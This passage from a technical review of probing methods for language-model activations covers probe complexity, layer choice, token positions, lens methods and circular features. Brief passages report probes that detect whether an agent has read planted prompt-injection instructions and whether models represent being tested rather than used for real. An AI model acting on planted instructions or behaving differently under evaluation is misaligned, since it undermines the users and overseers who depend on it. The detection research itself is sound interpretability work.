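On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe configurations on this layer. Ranking by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while ranking by description length gave the right order in all ten. Description length also varied less across random seeds. The first contextual layer had higher accuracy than the second with one seed and lower accuracy with another, but the two layers' description lengths remained clearly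 different.

Their other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β‖α) − average of log₂ p(labels | activations, weights)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, and the average is over weights drawn from β. This method removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, it left 33 to 75 units per layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones.

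The two codes usually agree, but they differed on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's trained second layer (56,800 bits) than for a randomly initialised one (54,300). The online code was shorter for the trained layer (55,000 bits) than for the random one (65,000). So the choice of code can affect whether training appears to have helped.

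Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues point out that the result also depends on the distribution α, which a researcher could choose to favour some probes over others. The online code does not require α, but it depends on the architecture, training procedure and block sizes. A short code also does not show which information the probe used. The tags in Voita and Titov's experiment would take about 5.1 million bits to encode without any model, but 173,000 with context-free word vectors. Most of the compression therefore comes from word identity, and a researcher still needs baselines to find out what context adds.

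### Accuracy plotted against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained many probes and plotted each one's accuracy against its complexity. In one set of experiments, they trained 50 probes for every combination of language, representation and task, with up to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units. To measure a probe's complexity, they trained the same architecture on shuffled labels and counted how many of those labels it could fit. Unlike in a control task, two occurrences of the same word may get different labels, and the fit is measured on the training data.

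For linear probes, they also used the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, and the nuclear norm, a smoother measure related to rank. On each plot, they kept only the probes that no other probe beat on both accuracy and simplicity. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises the representation. If a simple baseline's frontier lies above the network's at every level of complexity, the task provides no evidence that the network represents the property better than the baseline does.

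The plots show a problem with insisting on the simplest probes, which did best on one-hot vectors. These vectors encode only which word is present, and a very simple probe can use little else. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy and switched to dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. On that task, the area in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT still trailed slightly in Marathi, with 0.25 against 0.27, but the probes there had only about 3,000 training words.

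The plots take a lot of compute to produce, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure probe complexity. A limit on rank rules out some functions entirely, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty only discourages them. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues warn that different measures can lead to different scientific conclusions, and they advise publishing the curves along with the areas under them.

### The linear separability gap

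A cheaper comparison uses two probes on the same activations and labels. The linear separability gap is

gap = accuracy of the nonlinear probe − accuracy of the linear probe

A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes shows that the activations carry information the linear probe could not extract, but the size of the gap may depend on how the researcher defined the labels. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, although nonlinear probes could read the colours. When the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", linear probes reached 99% at the fourth layer. A piece's colour depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move and which colour that player has. This is the same structure as the product of two signs in the worked example above, which no linear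 rule can compute from the signs alone.

A small gap may mean that the property is linear, that the MLP is badly trained, or that there are too few examples for the MLP to learn what the linear probe misses.

Regularisation, which restrains a probe during training, can remove or reverse the gap. Hewitt and Liang's results show this for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word on which each word depends. Their simpler probe was bilinear, meaning it was linear in each of the two words' activations.

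| Training | Bilinear probe | MLP probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 89.0% | 92.3% | +3.3 |
| Dropout of 0.4 | 90.4% | 93.8% | +3.4 |
| Weight decay, chosen for selectivity | 91.0% | 90.5% | −0.5 |

Weight decay penalises large weights, and in the last row Hewitt and Liang used ten times as much of it on the MLP as on the bilinear probe. The activations were the same throughout, so a gap of −0.5 here can't mean that the information is fully linear. Each probe must be tuned separately for accuracy before we can infer much about the representation from the gap.

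Sample size matters because a nonlinear probe has many more candidate patterns. If an activation has 1,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, a probe that reads single coordinates has 1,000 candidates, while one that reads products of two coordinates has about 500,000. With 100 training examples, the best irrelevant coordinate will match a balanced yes-or-no label about 67% of the time by luck, and the best irrelevant product about 74%. If one product really predicts the label 70% of the time, training will probably select an accidental match instead, and the product probe will do no better than the single-coordinate probe on new data. With 10,000 examples, the best accidental matches fall to about 52%, so training can find the real product and the product probe does better.

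A researcher can check whether the gap between the two probes is an underestimate by training both on increasing amounts of data. If the gap is still growing at the full sample, it is probably too low. The researcher can also train the MLP to predict a label known to need a nonlinear decoder, such as whether two linearly readable properties agree. If the MLP fails on that label, a small gap on the property of interest is uninformative.

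Li and Subramani use the same name for a difference in selectivity:

selectivity gap = selectivity of the MLP − selectivity of the linear probe

The accuracy gap and the selectivity gap can have opposite signs. For Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probes, the accuracy gap is 97.3 − 97.2 = +0.1, and the selectivity gap is 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5. Li and Subramani found a negative selectivity gap on average for both properties they tested, even for lexemes, where the MLP was more accurate. They conclude that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. But when both probes are about equally accurate on the real task, the selectivity gap mostly reflects the difference in how well they memorise random labels, which is a property of the probes. The accuracy gap is then the better guide to whether the representation is linear.

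### The simplest adequate probe or the best one

Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes partly because of the mistakes their MLP probe made. It was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but it more often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, so its output reflected a distinction that the probe itself had learned. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that, since the MLP makes fewer mistakes overall, choosing a weaker probe increases the risk of misjudging what the representation contains.

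The two sides are answering different questions. Anyone who only wants to predict a property, such as a company building a monitor, can use whichever probe performs best, as long as it works on new data.

The simplest adequate probe suits questions about how the network arranges information. Ivanova and colleagues describe the probe's form as the hypothesis in such studies. A successful linear probe supports the hypothesis that a flat boundary separates the classes, whereas a successful five-layer MLP supports only a much vaguer one. The simplest adequate probe may still be nonlinear. Hewitt and Liang allow that an MLP may be better for dependency edges, where it was more accurate, as long as the researcher constrains it to improve selectivity.

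Researchers also use probes to find activity patterns to remove or alter. Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to limit the probe's capacity for this purpose. Simple probes might be more likely to find patterns the network uses, but the group noted in 2021 that nobody had shown this systematically.

### Controls in current use

Control tasks are still a standard check, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for probe accuracy in their 2026 review. Researchers now adapt the arbitrary labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone.

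The paper uses two controls to separate what the representation holds from what the probe learned. One gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activation and label. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

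Researchers also commonly report an MLP beside the linear probe, but small gaps between the two need careful reading because they can depend on the evaluation protocol. In the study of true medical statements described earlier, the average gap was 0.037 AUROC, compared with 0.023 under an earlier protocol. Among the combinations of model and writing style, only Llama-3-8B on text written like clinical notes showed a clear gain, of 0.059.

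*Refit the Probe* (2026) takes more precautions against the other explanations for a small gap. It compares a linear probe with an MLP of 256 hidden units at the layers where a network's record of its progress through a sequence becomes readable. It repeats each comparison with four random seeds and discards any set of linear probes in which one failed to finish training. It also assigns whole sequences to the training or test set before separating them into positions. Otherwise, neighbouring positions from one sequence could end up in both sets, and a probe could score well by recognising the sequence. With these controls, the MLP outscored the linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points at the key layers, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across seeds, although some earlier layers had larger gaps.

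## Which layers and token positions a linear probe can read

Fitting a separate probe to every layer gives a layer profile, a curve of probe score against depth. Li and Subramani plotted these profiles for a word's lexeme (its base form) and its inflection. They used 25 models, ranging from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama-3.1 8B, and texts in six languages. At each layer, they trained a linear probe and an MLP probe with 64 hidden units on the residual-stream activation at the word's last token.

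### Word identity fades and inflection stays

The table gives accuracy on English text for three of the models. Depth runs from 0% at the start of the network to 100% at its last layer.

| Model, property and probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, inflection, linear | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large, lexeme, linear | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
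| DeBERTa-v3-Large, lexeme, MLP | 92.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 | 57.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, lexeme, linear | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lexeme, linear | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, lexeme, MLP | 79.2 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 |

In English, a linear probe read inflection with about 90% accuracy or better at every depth in every model. Its accuracy on lexemes was high near the input and lower in later layers. In DeBERTa, which reads text in both directions, accuracy on lexemes fell steadily. In many of the models that generate text from left to right, including Gemma, it fell until the middle of the network and then partly recovered. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* probed newer Llama and Gemma models for the exact input token and found the same dip and recovery, followed by a second fall near the output.

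Li and Subramani describe word identity as increasingly nonlinear with depth. This fits the middle layers, where the MLP probe beat the linear probe by 11 points in DeBERTa and 29 in Qwen, but not DeBERTa's last layer, where both probes were right less than a third of the time. The MLP's failure there doesn't prove that the information is gone. This MLP compresses each activation to 64 numbers before choosing among a large set of lexemes, and on the last layer of Llama-3-8B it scored 18 points below the linear probe.

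A linear probe can sometimes identify a word better partway through the network than at its start. In Russian, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified 31.5% of lexemes at 0% depth and 96.0% at 25%. This is probably because the tokenizer splits many Russian words into pieces, and the representation at the last piece does not identify the word until attention has brought in information from the others. Accuracy declined most steeply later in the network for Turkish, from about 95% to 25% on average across models.

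Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones, so it can rise even when the probe reads the real labels no better. For inflection in DeBERTa, the linear probe's selectivity rose from 27.9 points at the start of the network to 68.1 at the end, mostly because accuracy on the random labels fell from 66.0% to 27.4%. A probe can learn random labels only by recognising the word, and words became harder to recognise. Accuracy on the real labels barely changed, so the rise doesn't show a growing representation of grammar. For lexemes, selectivity in English never exceeded 19 points at the depths in the table.

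Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflection because it limits which words can come next, and lose word identity as activations take in more context. They note that the difference may also come partly from task difficulty, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and most errors fall on rare words. Their results on public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B support the first explanation. Lexeme accuracy tended to decline during training while inflection accuracy stayed high, and task difficulty cannot explain the decline because the number of lexemes stayed the same.

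In the same study, probes in the middle layers identified lexemes with roughly 20–40% accuracy from attention outputs, which attention adds to the residual stream, and 60–90% from the stream itself. This supports the usual practice of probing the stream.

### Why middle layers often do best

Probes for more abstract properties tend to be most accurate at later layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks that use a text's activations to classify, group or rank it. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The average advantage was 2 to 16 points.

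Part of the explanation is that the last layer has a specialised job. It must support a prediction of the next token, and information about the text that doesn't help with that prediction may become harder to read. Skean and colleagues add a second explanation, based on compression. For one prompt, they stack the token activations into a matrix Z and take the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure how much the activations spread along each independent direction. If pᵢ is the share of the i-th eigenvalue in the total, the prompt entropy is

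S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy of a set of activations is 0 if they all lie along one direction and log 8, or about 2.1, if they spread evenly over eight directions. In Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues argue that these layers discard noise and keep the important information.

Their image models fit this account. Four models that do not generate images piece by piece improved all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next token, and it had both the entropy dip and the mid-depth peak. BERT fits less well. Its intermediate layers beat its last one even though its entropy stayed high throughout, so compression can't be the whole reason.

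*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* disputes the compression account. On the same benchmark, with different models, classification and retrieval scores rose at first, fell at 40–60% depth, and later recovered. The drop coincided with the low-entropy layers that Skean and colleagues consider the strongest. Scores usually peaked in the last few layers, though not reliably in the final one. The two papers agree that the last layer is a poor default, but disagree about which layer is best.

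In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) looked for a better default than the last layer, using more than 144,000 linear probes at several points inside each layer of image and language models. For language models, their best fixed choice was 60% of the way through the network, after the layer adds attention's output to the residual stream and rescales the result for the MLP. Probing there achieved on average 86% of the improvement over the last layer that an exhaustive search would have found, so it is a sensible first guess when there is no time to search.

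### How far to trust a peak

A default layer works only on average, and individual properties can be easiest to read far from it. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) probed a model that takes in sound directly and found that individual speech sounds were easiest to read at layer 11 of 48. By layer 24, the probe's macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights every class equally) had fallen to 0.13. An analyst who probed only that middle layer would have concluded that the model hardly represents speech sounds.

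The best layers for reading the same property also differ between models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had read instructions that an attacker planted in its material. The probes worked well across a wide range of layers in some models and a narrow range in others, so the paper recommends choosing the layer separately for each model. Further training of the same model may affect the choice of layer less. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes for truth peaked at intermediate layers, and that the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family it tested, although the base versions lost more accuracy in the later layers.

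Small studies can't support a detailed ranking of layers or properties. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Bouwens examined at which layers 16 categories of task become linearly readable in four chat models. Some, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable at earlier layers than others. But the study had only 215 prompts, about 13 per category. Bouwens compared the order of the categories between models using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With 16 categories, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.65 or higher.

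The order in which categories become readable also depended on how Bouwens prepared the activations. By default, Bouwens rescaled each coordinate to a common spread. The default rankings correlated at only 0.287 with rankings from unscaled activations, and at 0.101 with rankings from activations scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore reports only whether a category becomes readable early, in the middle or late.

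Picking the best layer from a noisy profile also inflates that layer's score. Suppose a network has 32 layers and a probe on any of them has a true accuracy of 80%. With 200 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 would measure about 86% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but the bias is still upward. The prompt-injection paper advises choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples and fixing that choice before the final test. The audio paper reports, next to each peak, the range of layers that reach at least 95% of it, which shows whether the exact choice matters.

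The best layer to probe can also depend on the data. Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs and tested them on corrupted copies. The more corrupted the copies were, the earlier in the network the best layer was. A layer chosen on clean data may therefore be the wrong one for a probe used on unusual inputs.

### Which token to read

A probe can miss a property if it reads the wrong token. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six open-weight models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They built a probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the difference between the two groups' average last-token activations and used this direction to score new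 prompts. They then checked whether the scores separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark.

Every model had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7. In Nemotron 49B, the last-token probe reached about 0.8 only in the earliest layers and stayed around chance after that. But when Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt, so those layers still carried the information at positions other than the last token.

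The early success may also have little to do with awareness of a test. Very early layers have done little processing, and benchmark questions differ from users' messages in wording and format, so the probe could be detecting those differences instead.

In a left-to-right model, each token can draw only on those before it, which is a reason to prefer late tokens. The last token has access to the whole text, while an average over all tokens includes early ones that had access to almost none of it. But the model also uses the last token to predict the next word. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites studies in which averaging did worse than the last token. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* mostly found that averaging did better when it tested whether activations group sentences by meaning, and McKenzie and colleagues, as described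 earlier, found the last token consistently poor for judging the stakes of a conversation.

These results are easier to reconcile if each property is concentrated at particular tokens. For detecting false answers, the hallucination paper reports that earlier work got the best results from the tokens that state the answer, such as "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large city on the coast". But finding those tokens requires the correct answer, which a deployed monitor does not have.

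*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) probed for how strongly a model prefers one task over another. The signal was strongest at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. In Gemma-3-27B, averaging over the tokens of the task description worked visibly worse. The best marker token differed between Gemma and Qwen, but the choice mattered little because probes trained at different positions in the middle and later layers learned nearly the same direction.

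### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Searching every layer and position in a model with 40 layers and 1,000 candidate positions would require training 40,000 probes, with labels for every position. Two methods use the model's own vocabulary to read an activation without labels.

A language model turns its last activation into words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the same step to an earlier layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) writes it as

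logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's final rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. In early layers it often does not, and the resulting words make little sense.

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026, corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final activation for a tiny change in coordinate j of the activation at layer ℓ. As Barez and colleagues explain, the change can also affect the final activations at later tokens. The lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts and positions:

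J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. *U-Space* (2026) explains the reason for averaging: a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general structure with the details of that prompt. The reading is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h))

As a simplified example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and the rows of W_U for "up" and "left" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an activation h = (3, 0), the logit lens gives "up" a score of 3 and "left" a score of 0. If the later layers swap the two coordinates on average, J̄h is (0, 3), and the Jacobian lens gives "up" a score of 0 and "left" a score of 3. If the later layers changed nothing, J̄ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would give the same scores.

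Apart from the rescaling, the Jacobian lens is a set of linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary, whose weights come from the model's later layers instead of from labels. It can therefore only find concepts that correspond to a token. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes its output as content that the model could put into words later. The output is not a forecast of the next word. Barez and colleagues report that the lens is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between roughly 38% and 92% of the network's depth.

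### Choosing positions by loudness

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, use the Jacobian lens to decide where to probe. They first list the tokens V that express a topic. For direction of movement, the list for one model had 446 entries, including translations and arrows. The loudness of an activation h is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to the list:

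loudness(h) = log Σ (probability of v under the lens), summed over all v in V

If the lens gives "left" and "right" 2% each and "up" and "down" 1% each, the total is 6% and the loudness is −2.8. If all four words get 0.1% each, the total is 0.4% and the loudness is −5.5. The activation in the first case is louder, although it does not favour "left" over "right".

Dimofte and colleagues tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as each model steered an agent through a grid maze, reasoning in writing before every move. To label a token in the reasoning, the team cut the reasoning off at that point, made the model answer immediately and recorded its move. They then chose the layer with the highest average loudness and, within each piece of reasoning, the loudest positions at that layer. The table gives balanced accuracy at those positions, where guessing among the four moves scores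 0.25.

| What reads the activation | GPT-OSS-20B, layer 15 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens alone | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Linear probe | 0.800 | 0.507 |
| MLP probe | 0.857 | 0.626 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, the lens's accuracy was close to chance, while a linear probe on the same activations read the move correctly 80% of the time. Loudness indicates that the model is processing something about direction, but a trained probe is still needed to tell which direction.

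The loudest layer was a good choice, but Dimofte and colleagues conclude that, for this topic, choosing it doesn't clearly improve on taking the middle layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, a range that includes the middle of the network. The best layer was 17, which beat the loudest layer by less than 0.02. In Qwen, layer 27 was best for the MLP, but a layer near the middle did equally well for the linear probe.

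Positions made a much larger difference. Probes on loud positions beat probes on random positions at every layer, by 0.12 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 in Qwen. To check whether the loud positions were just the places where the model writes "left" or "right", the team removed every such word and the two tokens on either side. Accuracy still rose with loudness. Accuracy on an unrelated topic, the layout of the grid, did not rise consistently with loudness.

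A second worry is that the labels came from the model's own answers, so the probe might only be reading what the model was about to say. The team therefore also trained probes to tell whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent, which they could check against the map. A linear probe trained on loud positions in GPT-OSS-20B had an accuracy of 0.60 on the quietest tenth of tokens and 0.91 on the loudest tenth.

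Loudness had a smaller advantage over simply choosing the closing punctuation mark. With one position per sentence, a linear probe scored 0.606 at the loudest token and 0.580 at the punctuation mark. The method also requires computing the lens for each model, which took most of the computing time in this study. The evidence so far covers two models, one environment and one topic. The team had meant the grid's layout to be a second topic, but linear probes could hardly read it anywhere, so it could not be used to test the method.

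### Why a peak does not locate the computation

A peak in a layer profile marks the layer where a given probe reads a property most easily at a given position. The network may have computed the property earlier, at another token, and copied it through attention. It may also still use the property in later layers, in a form that the probe reads badly.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decodability with causal effect in a 12-layer image transformer that counts shapes. They trained linear probes to read the count at each layer, and copied activations from one image's run into another's to see where this changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes read the count only weakly from image patches containing a shape. Yet copying the activations of such a patch from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one changed the network's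 answer from one to two. In the last layers, probes on the same patches were over 90% accurate, but copying the activations did not change the answer.

The mismatch was different at the token that the network uses for its final answer. Probes could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token's representation changed the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to the token in between, so later layers overwrote the copied representation. They call this explanation preliminary.

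Probe accuracy can also be the same at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes to distinguish two kinds of task in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The probes were 100% accurate at all 32 layers, which the paper attributes to telltale words in the prompts, such as "True" and "False". Changing the activations affected the model's behaviour most at layer 5, a difference between layers that probe accuracy did not reveal.

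## Features that no single direction captures

A linear probe can do badly on a property that the network represents linearly if the labels describe that property in the wrong terms. This happened with OthelloGPT, the 8-layer transformer mentioned earlier, which learned to predict legal Othello moves only from lists of previous moves. When *Emergent World Representations* (2022) probed it for the colour of each square, only nonlinear probes did well, so the network's representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear.

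### Changing the labels before the probe

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Probe and labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 74.8 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
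| MLP: black, white, empty | 88.6 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

At the start of the network, the linear probe for colours scored 62%, about the same as always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. It never got above 75% in later layers. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, because on average about half the board is full during a game. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention.

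A disc's colour is a product of two variables, its owner and whose turn it is. Black moves on odd turns and white on even turns, so a direction that gives black discs a high score on odd turns gives them a low score on even turns. An MLP can learn this product, but it was less accurate than the linear probe with better labels in every layer shown.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains why these labels suit the network. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so the network does not need to compute their colours. The paper found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even in a one-layer version of the network.

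Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network uses these directions. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for the disc's square to the residual stream and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 without the edit. An earlier, more complicated method, which edited activations through a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 errors.

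Before enlarging a probe, an analyst should ask whether the label combines simpler variables. For Othello, the analyst could check this quickly by training separate linear probes on odd and even turns. On odd turns "black" and "mine" are the same label, so the probe would succeed, and its success would point to the turn as the missing variable. A larger probe would raise the accuracy without identifying that variable.

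There may be no neutral way to label what a neuron represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron that holds the squared distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some features take more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, in calendar order.

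Suppose we number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday and place them evenly around a circle:

c = cos(2πk/7), s = sin(2πk/7)

The last column of the table shows the result of training a linear probe on c and s to output k as a single number.

| Day | k | c | s | Best linear estimate of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
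| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.0 |

This probe explains 66% of the variance in k, although c and s determine the day exactly. It places Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. Monday and Sunday are neighbours on the circle but have the labels 0 and 6, and no single direction can fit both facts.

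The solution is to train two linear outputs, one for c and one for s, and convert them to an angle. Suppose an activation is h = (2c, 2s, u), where u is unrelated to the day. The first output is then 0.5h₁ and the second is 0.5h₂. For a slightly noisy Wednesday, h = (−0.6, 1.8, 5), the outputs are −0.3 and 0.9, which give an angle of 108.4°. The days are 360/7 = 51.4° apart, so the estimate is k = 108.4/51.4 = 2.1. This is closest to 2, which is Wednesday. Only the conversion to an angle is nonlinear, and it has no weights to train.

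A linear classifier can identify the day without computing the angle. The seven points are the corners of a convex shape, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that the days form a circle. A straight line can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but no straight line in this plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

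If the days of the week lie on a circle, adding three days means rotating three steps, so Saturday plus three lands on Tuesday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle this way, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They reduced the activations to five principal components (the directions of greatest variation), trained a two-output linear probe on them, and then replaced the day's position on the circle with another day's. In early layers, this changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday problems right, about what guessing among seven days would give, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

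### Whether the gaps between the days mean anything

An angle between those for Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday evening, but the evidence is mixed. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early" moved a day's representation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. They doubt that the shifts encode time, because clock times moved the angle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

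They also moved the day's activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, in prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change outside the plane of the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by one to two hours. So the model does represent the time of day, but mostly in other directions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle holds seven separate states, although they note that this may not apply to naturally continuous quantities, such as colour.

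An activation's distance from the centre also carries information. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation stayed close to the angle of one of them but moved 21–27% closer to the centre. A probe that keeps only the angle loses this sign of uncertainty.

Context can also cause errors in a circle probe. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23. A probe fitted on short template sentences may therefore misplace days in ordinary text.

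### Numbers on a spiral

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a line with circular components. A simple helix with a period of 10 would place the number a at

(a, cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10))

The first coordinate gives the size of the number, and the other two give its last digit as an angle on a circle. The numbers 27 and 37 are therefore at the same angle but different heights. A linear probe could read size almost perfectly from this representation and still miss the circular part, which takes two more outputs to read.

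Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by combining the numbers' helices into the helix for the answer. Their interventions showed that the helix strongly affects addition and subtraction. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list another spiral that represents the periodic table in Llama 3 70B.

### Positions stored as magnitudes

A circle or a spiral lies within a small linear subspace, so a few linear outputs can read it. It is therefore debatable whether such features contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is linear. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear because they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and as nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues count them as counterexamples.

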